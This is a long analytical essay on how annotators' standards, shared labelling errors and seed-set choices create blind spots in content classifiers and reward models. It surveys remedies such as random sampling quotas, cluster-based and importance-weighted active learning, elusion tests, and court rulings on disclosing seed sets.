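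A newcomer can reveal how much an established group of annotators has come to share a way of labeling. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports a round in which a new annotator joined two experienced ones. All three agreed on only 39% of items, and the newcomer's chance-corrected agreement with each of the others was close to zero. A team that keeps annotators based on how well they agree with the others would drop the newcomer, although low agreement doesn't show who is wrong.

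The first judges can now influence automated judges too. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training frontier models, the developers draw criteria for their language-model judges from experts' annotations, then check the judges against such annotations. If the experts share a misreading, the check may not expose it. The paper also cites an analysis in which 77% of the guidelines for human evaluation had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case.

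Outsiders can seldom examine such effects in public data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets keep several people's separate labels for the same item. HelpSteer2, a popular dataset, gives only combined scores. MultiPref is an exception, with labels from crowd workers and screened experts who judged the same 10,461 comparisons. The paper found that groups of annotators disagreed substantially on individual items, which rankings of a handful of models can hide.

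### Standards that change as people grade

People may not know their own standard when they begin labeling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that builds automated graders for a language model's outputs. The practitioners marked some outputs good or bad, and the tool chose the graders that best matched those marks. For most of the practitioners, the model's task was to extract the names of things from 100 tweets.

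Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One participant instead twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades. Another said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

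This implies that the earliest labels tend to reflect the least settled standard, and that people may stick to that standard even after they change their minds. The sessions lasted about an hour, though, and Shankar and colleagues didn't measure how much the early grades affected the final graders.

In larger projects, labels from different stages end up in the same training set. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, so the roughly 10,800 comparisons used to train their first reward model were also used to train the last one. The labeling instructions for InstructGPT also changed over time, partly because the researchers came to understand better what they wanted to measure.

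Stiennon's team worried that labellers' criteria would drift away from the researchers', so they included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches. A change in how often labellers preferred one source would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a change in the standard, but someone still has to decide whether the change is an improvement.

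### Dialect and the identity of the judges

Labellers who follow the same instructions can share a bias that none of them notices. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that, in several popular hate speech datasets, features of African American English were associated with higher toxicity ratings. Models trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as they were other tweets. When the team told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to mark it as offensive. The tweets hadn't changed, so at least part of the problem came from how annotators judged them rather than which tweets were chosen.

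Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black language and harsher towards African American English. If most of the first judges held such beliefs, a team that screened new labellers for agreement with those judges would favour people who shared their beliefs.

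Reward models have a related weakness. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for texts in African American Language than for matching texts in mainstream English. This measurement doesn't isolate the cause. The judges may have been biased, the comparisons may have included too little of the dialect, or the base model may have handled it poorly.

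To isolate the judges' influence, researchers need different people to label the same examples. Goyal (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, did this with three pools of raters grouped by self-described identity. Many of the comments they labelled mentioned the identity groups concerned. Raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on their toxicity ratings of those comments, and the researchers then trained a separate model on each pool's labels.

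Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how far such differences carry over into trained language models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The team then trained language models on different groups' ratings, without a separate reward model, using the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared.

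Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberal or White participants gave more emotionally aware answers than those trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants, respectively. These gaps were modest, at 3 to 5 percentage points averaged over seven models. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A few people from each group would therefore not reliably represent that group's view.

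These experiments show that changing all the judges changes the model. None changed only the first judges and then tracked the effect through later hiring and labelling, so it is still an inference that a few early judgements lead to a lasting bias in this way.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Whether a model learns its labellers' mistakes depends on how those mistakes are distributed. Suppose a team labels 900 open threats and 100 coded ones, and 10% of the labels are wrong. In the first case, each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. In the second, all the labellers recognise open threats but none can read the code. Suppose also that the model can tell coded threats from ordinary notes, so that its score for coded threats matches the share of them that people marked harmful.

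| | Random mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Open threats marked harmful | About 810 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Coded threats marked harmful | About 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Wrong labels | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong labels after a majority vote of three people | 2.8% | 10% |
| Agreement between two labellers | 82% | 100% |
| Model's score for a coded threat | About 0.9 | 0 |

The model still flags coded threats when the labellers' mistakes are random, and more labels bring its score closer to 0.9. But if the labellers share the mistake of marking coded threats as harmless, more labels only strengthen its prediction that they are. Labellers who share the mistake also agree perfectly, so a team that judged quality by agreement would prefer them.

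Screening could also penalise a candidate who can recognise coded threats. If the researchers can't recognise them and 10% of the test items are coded threats, the candidate will agree with the researchers on at most 90% of the items. That is enough to pass a 75% cut-off, but feedback on the "wrong" answers could then teach the new labeller to mark coded threats as harmless.

Experiments support the claim that models tolerate random mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. Swapping 10% lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but it also shrank the gaps between the model's scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and performance still followed the same general trend as the number of comparisons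 grew. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from workers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve their reward model.

Tolerating random errors requires more labels. For close comparisons, if a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the signal shrinks to 1 − 2e of its original size, so a team needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to measure it equally well. That is about 1.6 times as many at 10% and 6 times as many at 30%. A team with thousands of examples of ordinary insults has enough to make up for the errors, but one with ten examples of a rare harm may not.

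Legal document review offers more evidence that imperfect judges can be good enough. Cormack and Grossman simulated a fallible reviewer in an experiment on eight legal matters. In Matter A, only 31% of the documents this reviewer accepted were relevant according to the final answer key, yet continuous active learning still found 75% of the relevant documents after 11,000 documents had been reviewed. In the four Enron matters, the reviewer recognised only 84% to 90% of the relevant documents, but the method again worked well.

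That is good evidence against the idea that only a senior lawyer should label the training documents, but weaker evidence about shared blind spots. The study counted a relevant document as found once the reviewer had seen it, even if the reviewer then marked it irrelevant. The reviewer's worst errors in Matter A were false alarms, which waste time but don't hide a subgroup. The reviewer had also accepted every document in the answer key there. Perhaps the lawyers who made the final decisions checked only documents that the first reviewer had accepted, in which case the key would lack anything that reviewer had wrongly rejected.

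Even a shared error does little damage if it doesn't favour one kind of answer over another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) systematically shifted ratings to imitate people who misjudge the scale. Reward models trained on the shifted ratings scored between 80.8% and 84.6% on a standard benchmark, compared with 84.3% without the shift. Shared errors are harmful when they are tied to a type of content, such as a dialect, a code or a style of answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models learn errors of this type, and gives the example of a bias that raises the chance of preferring an answer from 50% to 53%. That is equivalent to a lead of 0.12 points in the reward model's score. Under strong optimisation, with a β of 10 in the formula from the previous section, this lead would multiply the favoured answer's likelihood relative to the other by about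 3.3.

Real labeling mistakes are probably less random than the ones in these experiments. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Tests that flip labels evenly across a dataset may therefore overstate how well models tolerate wrong labels on the hardest cases.

### One standard or several

A single standard gives a company that blocks messages a rule it can explain and apply equally. It can also help keep labellers from rewarding something the developers never wanted, as happened in the 2019 summary project. If the standard is wrong, the company can correct it in one place.

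Methods for enforcing one standard usually assume that each item has a correct label and that disagreement merely obscures it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe this assumption and argue that tasks involving personal values should preserve disagreement. Some teams discard disputed items. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should apply a user's stored preferences, includes only items on which all three annotators agreed. This makes the correct answers clearer but removes the cases that would show where people's standards differ.

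Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement. Each figure below is the fall in the toxicity score compared with an untrained model.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

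Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the last method had far fewer examples than the others. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per answer. This suggests that the strength of the minority's view was useful information. A single language model scored the toxicity of the results, and people might rank the methods differently.

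Preserving disagreement between labellers can also help reveal a blind spot. Suppose one labeller in ten recognises coded threats. A majority vote of three people would mark only 2.8% of the coded threats as harmful. A model trained on the individual labels would score them at about 0.1, too low to flag but well above the score of an ordinary note about a school. Relevance feedback could then bring them to people's attention much sooner.

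The team still shouldn't settle this case by averaging, because the question is partly factual. Nine labellers have missed the meaning and one has understood it, so the team should find out what that person knows and correct the other labels. When people understand a joke equally well but disagree about whether it is offensive, the team can't correct the labels this way, and someone has to choose whose judgement counts. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. A company can do this and still enforce one policy, but only if it has kept the individual labels and some record of who gave them.

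## What brings a model back from a poor start, and at what cost?

Even excellent labellers can't correct a model's mistakes on messages they never see. If a classifier scores coded threats near 0 and its scores also determine which messages people label, those threats have to reach labellers some other way, most simply through random sampling.

### A quota of random labels

If a team picks part of each batch at random, a person might label any message, whatever its score. In the running example, one message in 1,000 is a coded threat, so a random sample of n messages has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of including at least one. That chance reaches 95% at about 3,000 messages. If 200 of the 1,000 messages labeled in each batch are random, reaching 3,000 takes 15 batches, or 15,000 labels in all.

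One example may be too few to change what the model does, and serious harms can be much rarer than this.

| How common the subgroup is | Random labels for a 95% chance of one example | Random labels for a 95% chance of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 (the coded threats) | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 5,900 (hateful content with threats in OpenAI's sample) | 17,600 | 92,400 |
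| 1 in 59,000 (a tenth of that content) | 176,000 | 924,000 |

The team may not have to find all ten coded threats by chance. The quota is mainly needed to find the first one. After that, the team can search for similar threats, and the retrained model may score them higher.

Labeling randomly chosen examples leaves fewer labels for the examples the model would have chosen, and the effect on performance varies a lot between tasks. Starting from one-sided seed sets, Silcock and Löwe got an F1 of 0.41 on news when all the later examples were chosen at random, compared with 0.73 for least-confidence sampling. On hate speech, random sampling did better, at 0.13 compared with 0.06. They didn't test a mixture of the two. Gonsior and colleagues cite one study in which random sampling beat most active learning strategies in 89% of experiments, and another in which more than half of the strategies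 had no significant advantage over it. These comparisons suggest that replacing a fifth of the model's choices with random ones will often lower performance only slightly, though few of them involve classes as rare as serious harms.

A team training a reward model can reserve a quota of random pairs in the same way. If the longer answer is the less accurate one in 1% of pairs, 300 random comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one such pair. The pool should include some answers from older models, in case the newest one has almost stopped writing short answers.

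### Spreading out the first labels

A team can also try to prevent the gap by choosing the seed set more carefully. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) proposes a method called TypiClust, which needs no labels to begin. A network first learns to represent the items from unlabelled data. TypiClust then divides the items into as many clusters as there will be labels after the next batch, so there are at least as many clusters without a labelled item as there are new labels to assign. It picks the most typical item from each of the largest of these unlabelled clusters, meaning the item with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

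TypiClust helps most when labels are very scarce, and it fell behind other methods when many labels were available. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers combined it with a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures. With ten labels, accuracy reached 93.2%, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

Hacohen and colleagues explain this reversal with a model of two regions, one easier to learn than the other. Suppose 80% of items are in the easy region, error in each region falls exponentially as labels accumulate there, and the hard region needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error. After m random labels, the overall error is

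0.8 × exp(−0.8m) + 0.2 × exp(−0.02m)

At that point, extra labels reduce the error at a rate of 0.8 × exp(−0.8m) per label in the easy region and 0.02 × exp(−0.02m) per label in the hard region. Labels in the easy region reduce the error more until m is about 4.7, and labels in the hard region do after that. Real tasks can need far more labels to reach this switch, and Hacohen and colleagues leave open how to predict when it happens. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), proposes a test of which kind of rule suits the current budget.

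An early model's poor estimates of its own uncertainty don't fully explain why uncertainty sampling starts badly. Hacohen and colleagues took uncertainty scores from a network trained on every CIFAR-10 label, and choosing the images with the highest scores still worked badly when only a few images were labeled.

*Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber, 2020) introduces ALPS, which uses a pretrained language model to choose the first batch of text to label. ALPS measures how improbable a random 15% of the words in each sentence are under the model. It then clusters the sentences by these values and picks the one nearest the centre of each cluster. In tests with ten rounds of 100 labels, ALPS gave the highest accuracy in the early rounds on news and on two collections of reviews. Choosing the starting set carefully may not always be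 worthwhile, since Gonsior and colleagues cite a study in which random sets did as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods.

Neither method is designed to find rare harms. With 1,000 labels and 100,000 messages, TypiClust's clusters contain 100 messages on average, so the coded threats could fill a cluster, and a single label would then reveal them. But if the threats are scattered among harmless notes about schools, the most typical message in each cluster will almost certainly be harmless. ALPS is more likely to pick out a code made of odd words than a threat made of ordinary ones. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, are pessimistic about cluster-based starts for extremely rare classes, because the majority class is often so diverse that the clusters miss the rare one.

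A pretrained model can look for rare classes more directly if the team can name them. In *Single-Pass Object-Focused Data Selection*, Popp, Metzen and colleagues (2024) give a large vision model a list of class names and have it find likely examples in unlabelled photographs. Their program begins with the class with the fewest detections and picks a varied set of examples for people to label. Active learning consistently did better when it started from these images than when it started from a random selection. A safety team could use a language model to search for coded threats in a similar way, but only if the team had put them on the list.

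### Sampling within clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu propose random sampling within clusters as the remedy for their trap on the line. Their algorithm starts with a tree of clusters, each divided into smaller ones. It draws random items from the whole collection for labeling and counts the positive and negative labels in every branch. When the counts show that a cluster's parts are purer than the whole, it splits the cluster, then samples more from the mixed parts than from the pure ones. At the end, it gives every item the majority label of its cluster, and the team can train any kind of classifier on the result.

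Suppose the first split on the line separates the two left-hand groups from the other two. The overlooked positive group makes up a tenth of the left-hand cluster, so labeling ten random points from that cluster has a 65% chance of including at least one from the group. That chance no longer depends on the group's distance from the current cut-off.

If the tree can be cut into m nearly pure clusters, this approach provably needs a number of labels roughly proportional to m. With the setting Dasgupta and Hsu used in their experiments, the final error is very likely to be at most three times that of the best such division, plus a tolerance η. For simple random sampling within the tree, the bound on the number of labels is proportional to m/η times a logarithmic factor.

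The guarantee is less useful for a rare harm because it covers overall error. Calling every coded threat harmless adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error, so η would have to be below 0.001 to rule this out. With 20 clusters, 3m/η would then be more than 60,000, in a collection of only 100,000 messages. The algorithm may do much better than this bound.

Suppose the messages form 20 clusters of 5,000, and all the coded threats are in the cluster about schools, where they make up 2% of the messages. About 150 random labels from that cluster would have a 95% chance of including a threat. But the team doesn't know which cluster to check, and labeling 150 messages from each would take 3,000 labels, the same as plain random sampling. Clustering reduces the number of labels needed only after the first threat is found, when the algorithm can sample the school cluster more heavily. The algorithm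 must then separate the threats from the harmless messages in that cluster, or it will give them all the majority label, "harmless".

Labels can also go to the wrong cluster. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters of equal size, one in which 5% of items have the minority label and one in which 50% do. Their rule takes ten times as many labels from the evenly mixed cluster, even if splitting it further wouldn't improve it and splitting the other cluster would leave no errors there. In a safety team's data, the evenly mixed cluster might contain insults that people can't agree on, while the other contains the coded threats.

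### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

If a program selects items with known probabilities, a team can correct for the selection afterwards. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, give each labelled item a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability with which the program selected it. Let L be the model's loss on the item, a measure of how wrong the model is. The item adds L/p to the total if a person labels it and nothing if nobody does. On average, it therefore adds

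p × (L/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = L

This is exactly what the item would add if people labelled everything, so the weighted total is right on average even if the program is much more likely to select some items than others. If p is zero, nobody ever labels the item, so it never adds to the total, and the team has no label to weight more heavily.

A total that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a typical run. Suppose each of 100 coded threats has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. In about 90% of runs, the program selects none of them, and the model learns nothing about them. In most of the other runs, it selects one and gives it a weight of 1,000. The errors average out over many runs, but a team may be able to do only one.

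The method therefore depends on choosing p, the probability that a person labels an item, well. In one version, Beygelzimer and colleagues keep every candidate model that fits the weighted labels nearly as well as the best one. They set p to the largest difference in loss between any two of these models on the item. In the example on the line, the candidate cut-offs disagree about the overlooked group, so p is 1 and a person labels any point that arrives from it. With enough labels, this algorithm converges on the best model available to it.

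A more practical version trains ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and bases p on how much they disagree, with a minimum of 0.1. On a spam dataset, it had an error rate of 9.0% after using 44.2% of the labels, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training on all of them. Across five standard datasets, it used between 40% and 82% of the labels. These reductions are useful, but far smaller than the 500-fold reduction that Lewis and Gale reported for uncertainty sampling.

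The minimum of 0.1 gives every message at least a one in ten chance of selection, whatever the trees predict. If all ten trees confidently misclassify the 100 coded threats, people still see about ten of them. The minimum also requires people to label about 10,000 of every 100,000 messages, even if the trees agree on all of them.

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction is exact because the probabilities the algorithm used are known. A team can't use these weights to repair a seed set built by keyword search, because it can't know how likely it was to think of the word that matched a particular message.

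When a program picks from a fixed pool, each pick changes what is left, which complicates the weights. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that allow for this. They also point out that the program can easily avoid zero probabilities by picking at random with some small probability and otherwise following its usual rule. If the program ignores some items completely, the estimated loss leaves out exactly those items' contribution. For example, if it ignores the 100 coded threats and the model gets them all wrong, the estimated error rate is only 0.1 percentage points too low, which a team could easily overlook.

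Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights improved a simple linear model but left neural networks about the same or slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its loss on them misleadingly low. Active learning picks difficult examples, which raises the measured loss. If the weights remove only the second error, nothing offsets the first.

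Those tests used pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights to matter more when classes are very unbalanced. They also recommend using the weights to evaluate a finished model, where they see little downside. But for training a classifier built on a large language model, the random picks may matter more than the weights, because they can supply the first example of a coded threat, while the weights only change how much a labelled example counts.

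### Sending people to look

Attenberg and Provost worked on classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages containing material such as hate speech or pornography. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable. They proposed "guided learning", in which people search for examples of each class instead of labelling the ones a program selects, as in active learning. On text collections with roughly 20 to 200 ordinary pages for each target page, guided learning improved accuracy much faster than active learning did. They concluded that the main difficulty was finding any examples of the rare class, rather than finding especially informative ones.

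The experiment doesn't show whether a search would find every subgroup. Attenberg and Provost simulated the searchers by drawing random examples from each class, using labels they already had. Real searchers tend to find the kinds of page they think of, so the simulation left out a bias that can cause blind spots. They recognised a related bias in filters based on selected phrases, which skew the data towards particular subtypes. In their company's working system, they found that combining searching with active learning worked better than either alone.

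Searching can find rare examples much faster than random labelling. If someone labels 300 messages an hour, finding one coded threat by chance takes over three hours on average. A searcher who has some idea of what to look for might find one in an hour. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found in simulations that early searches can supply a classifier with rare positive documents without making it worse on new documents. But documents found by searching don't give an unbiased estimate of performance, so a team still needs to label a random sample for testing.

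A team can also pay people to find or write harmful messages that the current classifier confidently scores as harmless. If someone submits the friendly note about the recipient's children and it scores 0.02, the team learns that the classifier misses coded threats, even if no one on the team had thought of them. The results depend on what the participants know, so it would help to include people who have received such threats. Participants may keep submitting variations on one successful trick unless the team pays less for near-copies.

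### Examples written by a language model

A language model can write examples of a rare harm in minutes, so nobody has to find them in real traffic. Suppose a team asks a model for threats, and 1% of those it writes are coded rather than open. Then 300 written threats have a 95% chance of including a coded one. If 1 in 1,000 real messages is a coded threat, the team would need 3,000 random messages for the same chance. But if the request produces only open threats, repeating it won't help.

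GPT-3's examples did little to improve self-harm detection in OpenAI's moderation classifier, but a more careful request to a newer model may help. The team could first ask for 50 ways to frighten someone without using violent words, then for several examples of each. It could also use each generated example as a search query and have people label the real messages that most resemble it. The classifier would then learn from real messages, so an unrealistic example would do less damage than if it were added directly to the training set. Legal review offers some support for this approach, since artificial seed documents worked about as well there as real ones.

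Letting the classifier label the items it is confident about takes even less human labelling, but it can make a poor start worse. Kozal and Woźniak simulated this with artificial data in *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* (2023). Their model labelled items itself when its confidence was above 95% and was given the true label when its confidence was below 70%. One class began with four times as many examples as the other, and after about 800 steps it had nearly five times as many. The balance improved over time when they added a filter that rejects the model's own label if that class already makes up more than an equal share of the last 50 labels. The filter wouldn't protect the coded threats, however, because it counts only whole classes, and the open threats would make the harmful class look well supplied.

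### Which gaps each remedy can reach

The experiments used different tasks and budgets, so the ratings below are inferred from how the methods work. A subgroup is "unusual" if the model represents it differently from harmless messages, and "harmless-looking" if the model represents it much like them, as with the notes about schools.

| Remedy | Subgroup the team can name | Unknown, unusual subgroup | Unknown, harmless-looking subgroup | Main cost |
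|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quota | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly | About 1,000 random labels per coded threat |
| Seed set chosen for spread | Sometimes | Often | Seldom | Computing time |
| Hierarchical sampling | Slowly | Faster after the first example | Slowly, and may not separate it | Labels in every cluster |
| Importance weighting | Only with a minimum probability | Only with a minimum probability | Only with a minimum probability | Labels needed to maintain the minimum |
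| Guided search | Quickly | By luck | By luck | Skilled people's time |
| Paying people to fool the classifier | Quickly | If a participant knows of it | If a participant knows of it | Payments and checking |
| Examples written by a model | Quickly | If the model happens to write it | If the model happens to write it | Checking, and unrealistic text |

Discriminative active learning recovered the omitted hate speech best in Silcock and Löwe's test. It can find much the same kinds of missing messages as a spread-out seed set, because both depend on those messages looking different from the labelled ones. None of these remedies helps if labellers see a coded threat and mark it harmless.

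A team with 15,000 labels might use 3,000 of them on random messages, then follow up whatever it finds with searches and model-written examples. The random sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one coded threat. For a subgroup that makes up only 1 in 59,000 messages, the chance would be 5%, and the team would have to rely mostly on people who already know what such messages look like.

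## How can a blind spot be found, and should the first labels be disclosed?

In the running example, a test set gathered by the same keyword search as the seed set contains no coded threats, so the classifier's measured recall is 90% instead of the true 81%. Collecting more test messages the same way only makes the team more confident in the wrong figure, because the margin of error at 95% confidence shrinks from about 2 percentage points with 1,000 threats in the test set to 0.6 with 10,000.

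Labels collected through active learning have a similar flaw. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* that the sample is biased because the model chooses which documents people label. They recommend measuring recall with a new random sample that includes documents nobody has reviewed.

### Reading what the classifier rejected

Lawyers use a check of this kind called an elusion test. People read a random sample of the items the model rejected and count how many belong to the target class. In the running example, the classifier rejects 99,100 messages, of which 190 are harmful (90 open threats and 100 coded ones). The elusion rate is therefore 0.19%.

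A random sample of 1,500 rejected messages contains about three harmful ones on average, but it has a 6% chance of containing none. A sample with none would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an elusion rate of 0.2%, or about 200 missed messages. Since the classifier found 810, it could be missing one harmful message in five.

Suppose readers find three harmful messages instead. The best estimate is then 198 misses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 580, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. The messages themselves may be more useful than the estimate. The sample has a 78% chance of including at least one coded threat, and if a reader understands it, the team can search for others like it.

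An elusion rate can also be low just because the target class is rare. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (Peck, 2015), a lawsuit between two mining companies, one side planned to sample the documents its model had rejected and stop if the share that lawyers reversed was within the margin of error. The parties' agreement defined a valid sample as one with a margin of 2 percentage points. The judge approved the agreement, though he had told the lawyers that it was "somewhat vague and generic". If the stopping rule meant 2%, a classifier that flagged nothing would pass it in the running example, because only 1% of the messages are harmful. An elusion rate is therefore informative only alongside the prevalence or an estimate of recall.

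### Getting more from 1,500 labels

In stratified sampling, a team divides the rejected messages into groups and labels a random sample from each. It can label more messages from the groups where it expects to find misses. To estimate the total number of misses, it weights each labelled message by 1/p, where p is the message's probability of being sampled. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the same weight for training.

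Suppose the team divides the messages by score. All the missed open threats score at least 0.1, and all the coded ones score less.

| Score of rejected messages | Messages | Harmful messages | Labels | Each label counts for | Harmful messages found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 3,000 | 90 open threats | 750 | 4 | 22.5 |
| Below 0.1 | 96,100 | 100 coded threats | 750 | 128 | 0.8 |

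If readers find 22 threats in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 22 × 4 + 128 = 216 misses, close to the true 190. But they have a 46% chance of finding none in the second group. The estimate is then 88 misses, and the team concludes that recall is 90%, the same wrong figure the keyword test gave.

Dividing by score gives a much better estimate of the missed open threats, but it moves labels away from the messages the classifier is confident about, where a blind spot is likely to be. As a result, the chance of seeing any coded threat falls from 78% to 54%. Dividing by topic avoids this because it guarantees that people read some messages about schools, whatever their scores. But it raises the chance of finding a coded threat only if the team happens to put extra labels into the right topic.

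A second model can also help. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model labels every item and people label a random sample. The sample is then used to correct the model's count:

estimated misses = number the model marks harmful + N × average of (human label − model label)

Here N is the number of rejected messages, a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the average is over the random sample. Suppose a language model marks 100 of the 99,100 messages harmful. Of those, 80 are open threats and 20 are harmless. The model misses the other 10 open threats and all 100 coded ones. On average, the correction adds 110 for the missed threats and subtracts 20 for the harmless messages, so the estimate averages 190, the true number of harmful messages. With 1,500 human labels, the standard error is about 93 messages, compared with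 112 for human labels alone.

The gain is modest because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from threats that the language model also misses. If a less careful model wrongly flagged several hundred harmless messages, correcting for them would add more noise than its correct labels removed.

The method weights each difference by 1/p, where p is the item's probability of being selected for human labeling, so every p must be known and above zero. If the human labels come from a review queue that never includes a coded threat, the correction accounts only for the 10 overlooked open threats and the 20 false alarms. The estimate then settles at 90 misses instead of 190, however many labels people add.

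### Tests for a particular subgroup

Measuring a classifier's performance on a subgroup takes much less work once someone has named the subgroup. A person who knows the code could write 100 coded threats in an afternoon, and the classifier in the running example would flag none of them. Even a small test can expose a failure this large, but showing that a classifier works takes more examples. A classifier that flags all 30 threats in a test could still miss about 10% of similar threats.

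HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, applies this idea to hate speech. It has 3,728 short texts divided into 29 tests for cases such as threats, misspelled slurs and replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier work and interviewing people at civil society organisations. Many of the texts use the same template with different target groups, so a user can see whether a classifier protects some groups better than others. The researchers warn that passing a test shows only the absence of a particular weakness. A suite like this will miss a classifier's weakness on coded threats unless one of the suite's writers thought to test for them.

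A team can report recall separately for categories the system already records, such as language, message length or file type, without having to guess what is missing. Guha and colleagues describe a dispute in *Epic v. Apple* in which the plaintiffs argued that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. Apple could therefore exceed 75% recall overall while finding just 57% of the other relevant documents. Recall by recorded type would have shown this immediately. This breakdown wouldn't help with coded threats if they have the same language, length and format as ordinary messages.

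### What an outsider could learn from the seed set

People outside the team may know about subgroups that its members don't, so courts have had to decide whether the other side in a lawsuit can see the first labels. In *Da Silva Moore* (2012), the first published opinion to approve technology-assisted review, the defendant volunteered to hand over its seed documents and its lawyers' decisions about them, except for privileged material. Judge Andrew Peck recommended this openness to future litigants. The parties still fought over the relevance of individual documents, according to *Safeguarding the Seed Set* (Facciola and Favro, 2015).

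In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, by contrast, sharing the seed documents seems to have helped. Bridgestone offered them to IBM, and the judge expected "full openness". According to Peck's opinion, the parties later told that judge that some seed documents marked non-responsive (outside the scope of the request) were responsive.

The plaintiffs in *Biomet M2A Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* (Miller, 2013) wanted to know which documents had trained the model, called seed documents, so that they could write search terms for the documents it had excluded. This is a sensible way to look for a blind spot, since a reader who sees only open threats in a seed set may think to search for coded ones. Biomet had already handed over the relevant seed documents among many others, but refused to identify them. Judge Miller held that the court had no discretion to order Biomet to identify them,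 but he urged the company to "re-think its refusal" and warned that an unexplained lack of cooperation can make a court wonder what a party is hiding.

By 2015, Peck described the decisions as split. *Rio Tinto* left the question open because the parties had agreed to share their control sets, the random samples used to test the model. It called the seed set "much less significant" under continuous active learning and suggested other checks: estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what a party hands over, and sampling the documents that party rejected. It also warned against holding trained models to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because arguments about the process could cost more than the models save.

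These checks are useful because they can detect a miss whatever caused it. But the claim about continuous active learning relied on Cormack and Grossman's 2014 experiments, which measured overall recall, and an elusion test of ordinary size provides little information about a small subgroup. Peck's suggestion to look for gaps may be more useful for small subgroups. For example, a lawyer who knows that managers met every month will notice if one month's documents are missing.

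### The lawyers' objection

Facciola, a retired magistrate judge, and Favro, then a lawyer at a company that sold review software, argued that the seed set can reveal how a lawyer thinks. US courts protect a lawyer's "work product", which includes theories and opinions formed while preparing a case. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), partly to stop one side from benefiting from the other's work without doing its own. Courts have since applied it to a lawyer's choice of documents for preparing a witness. If a lawyer in the price-fixing case trained the model on emails about lunch invitations, the plaintiffs might learn from that choice which evidence the lawyer considered most dangerous.

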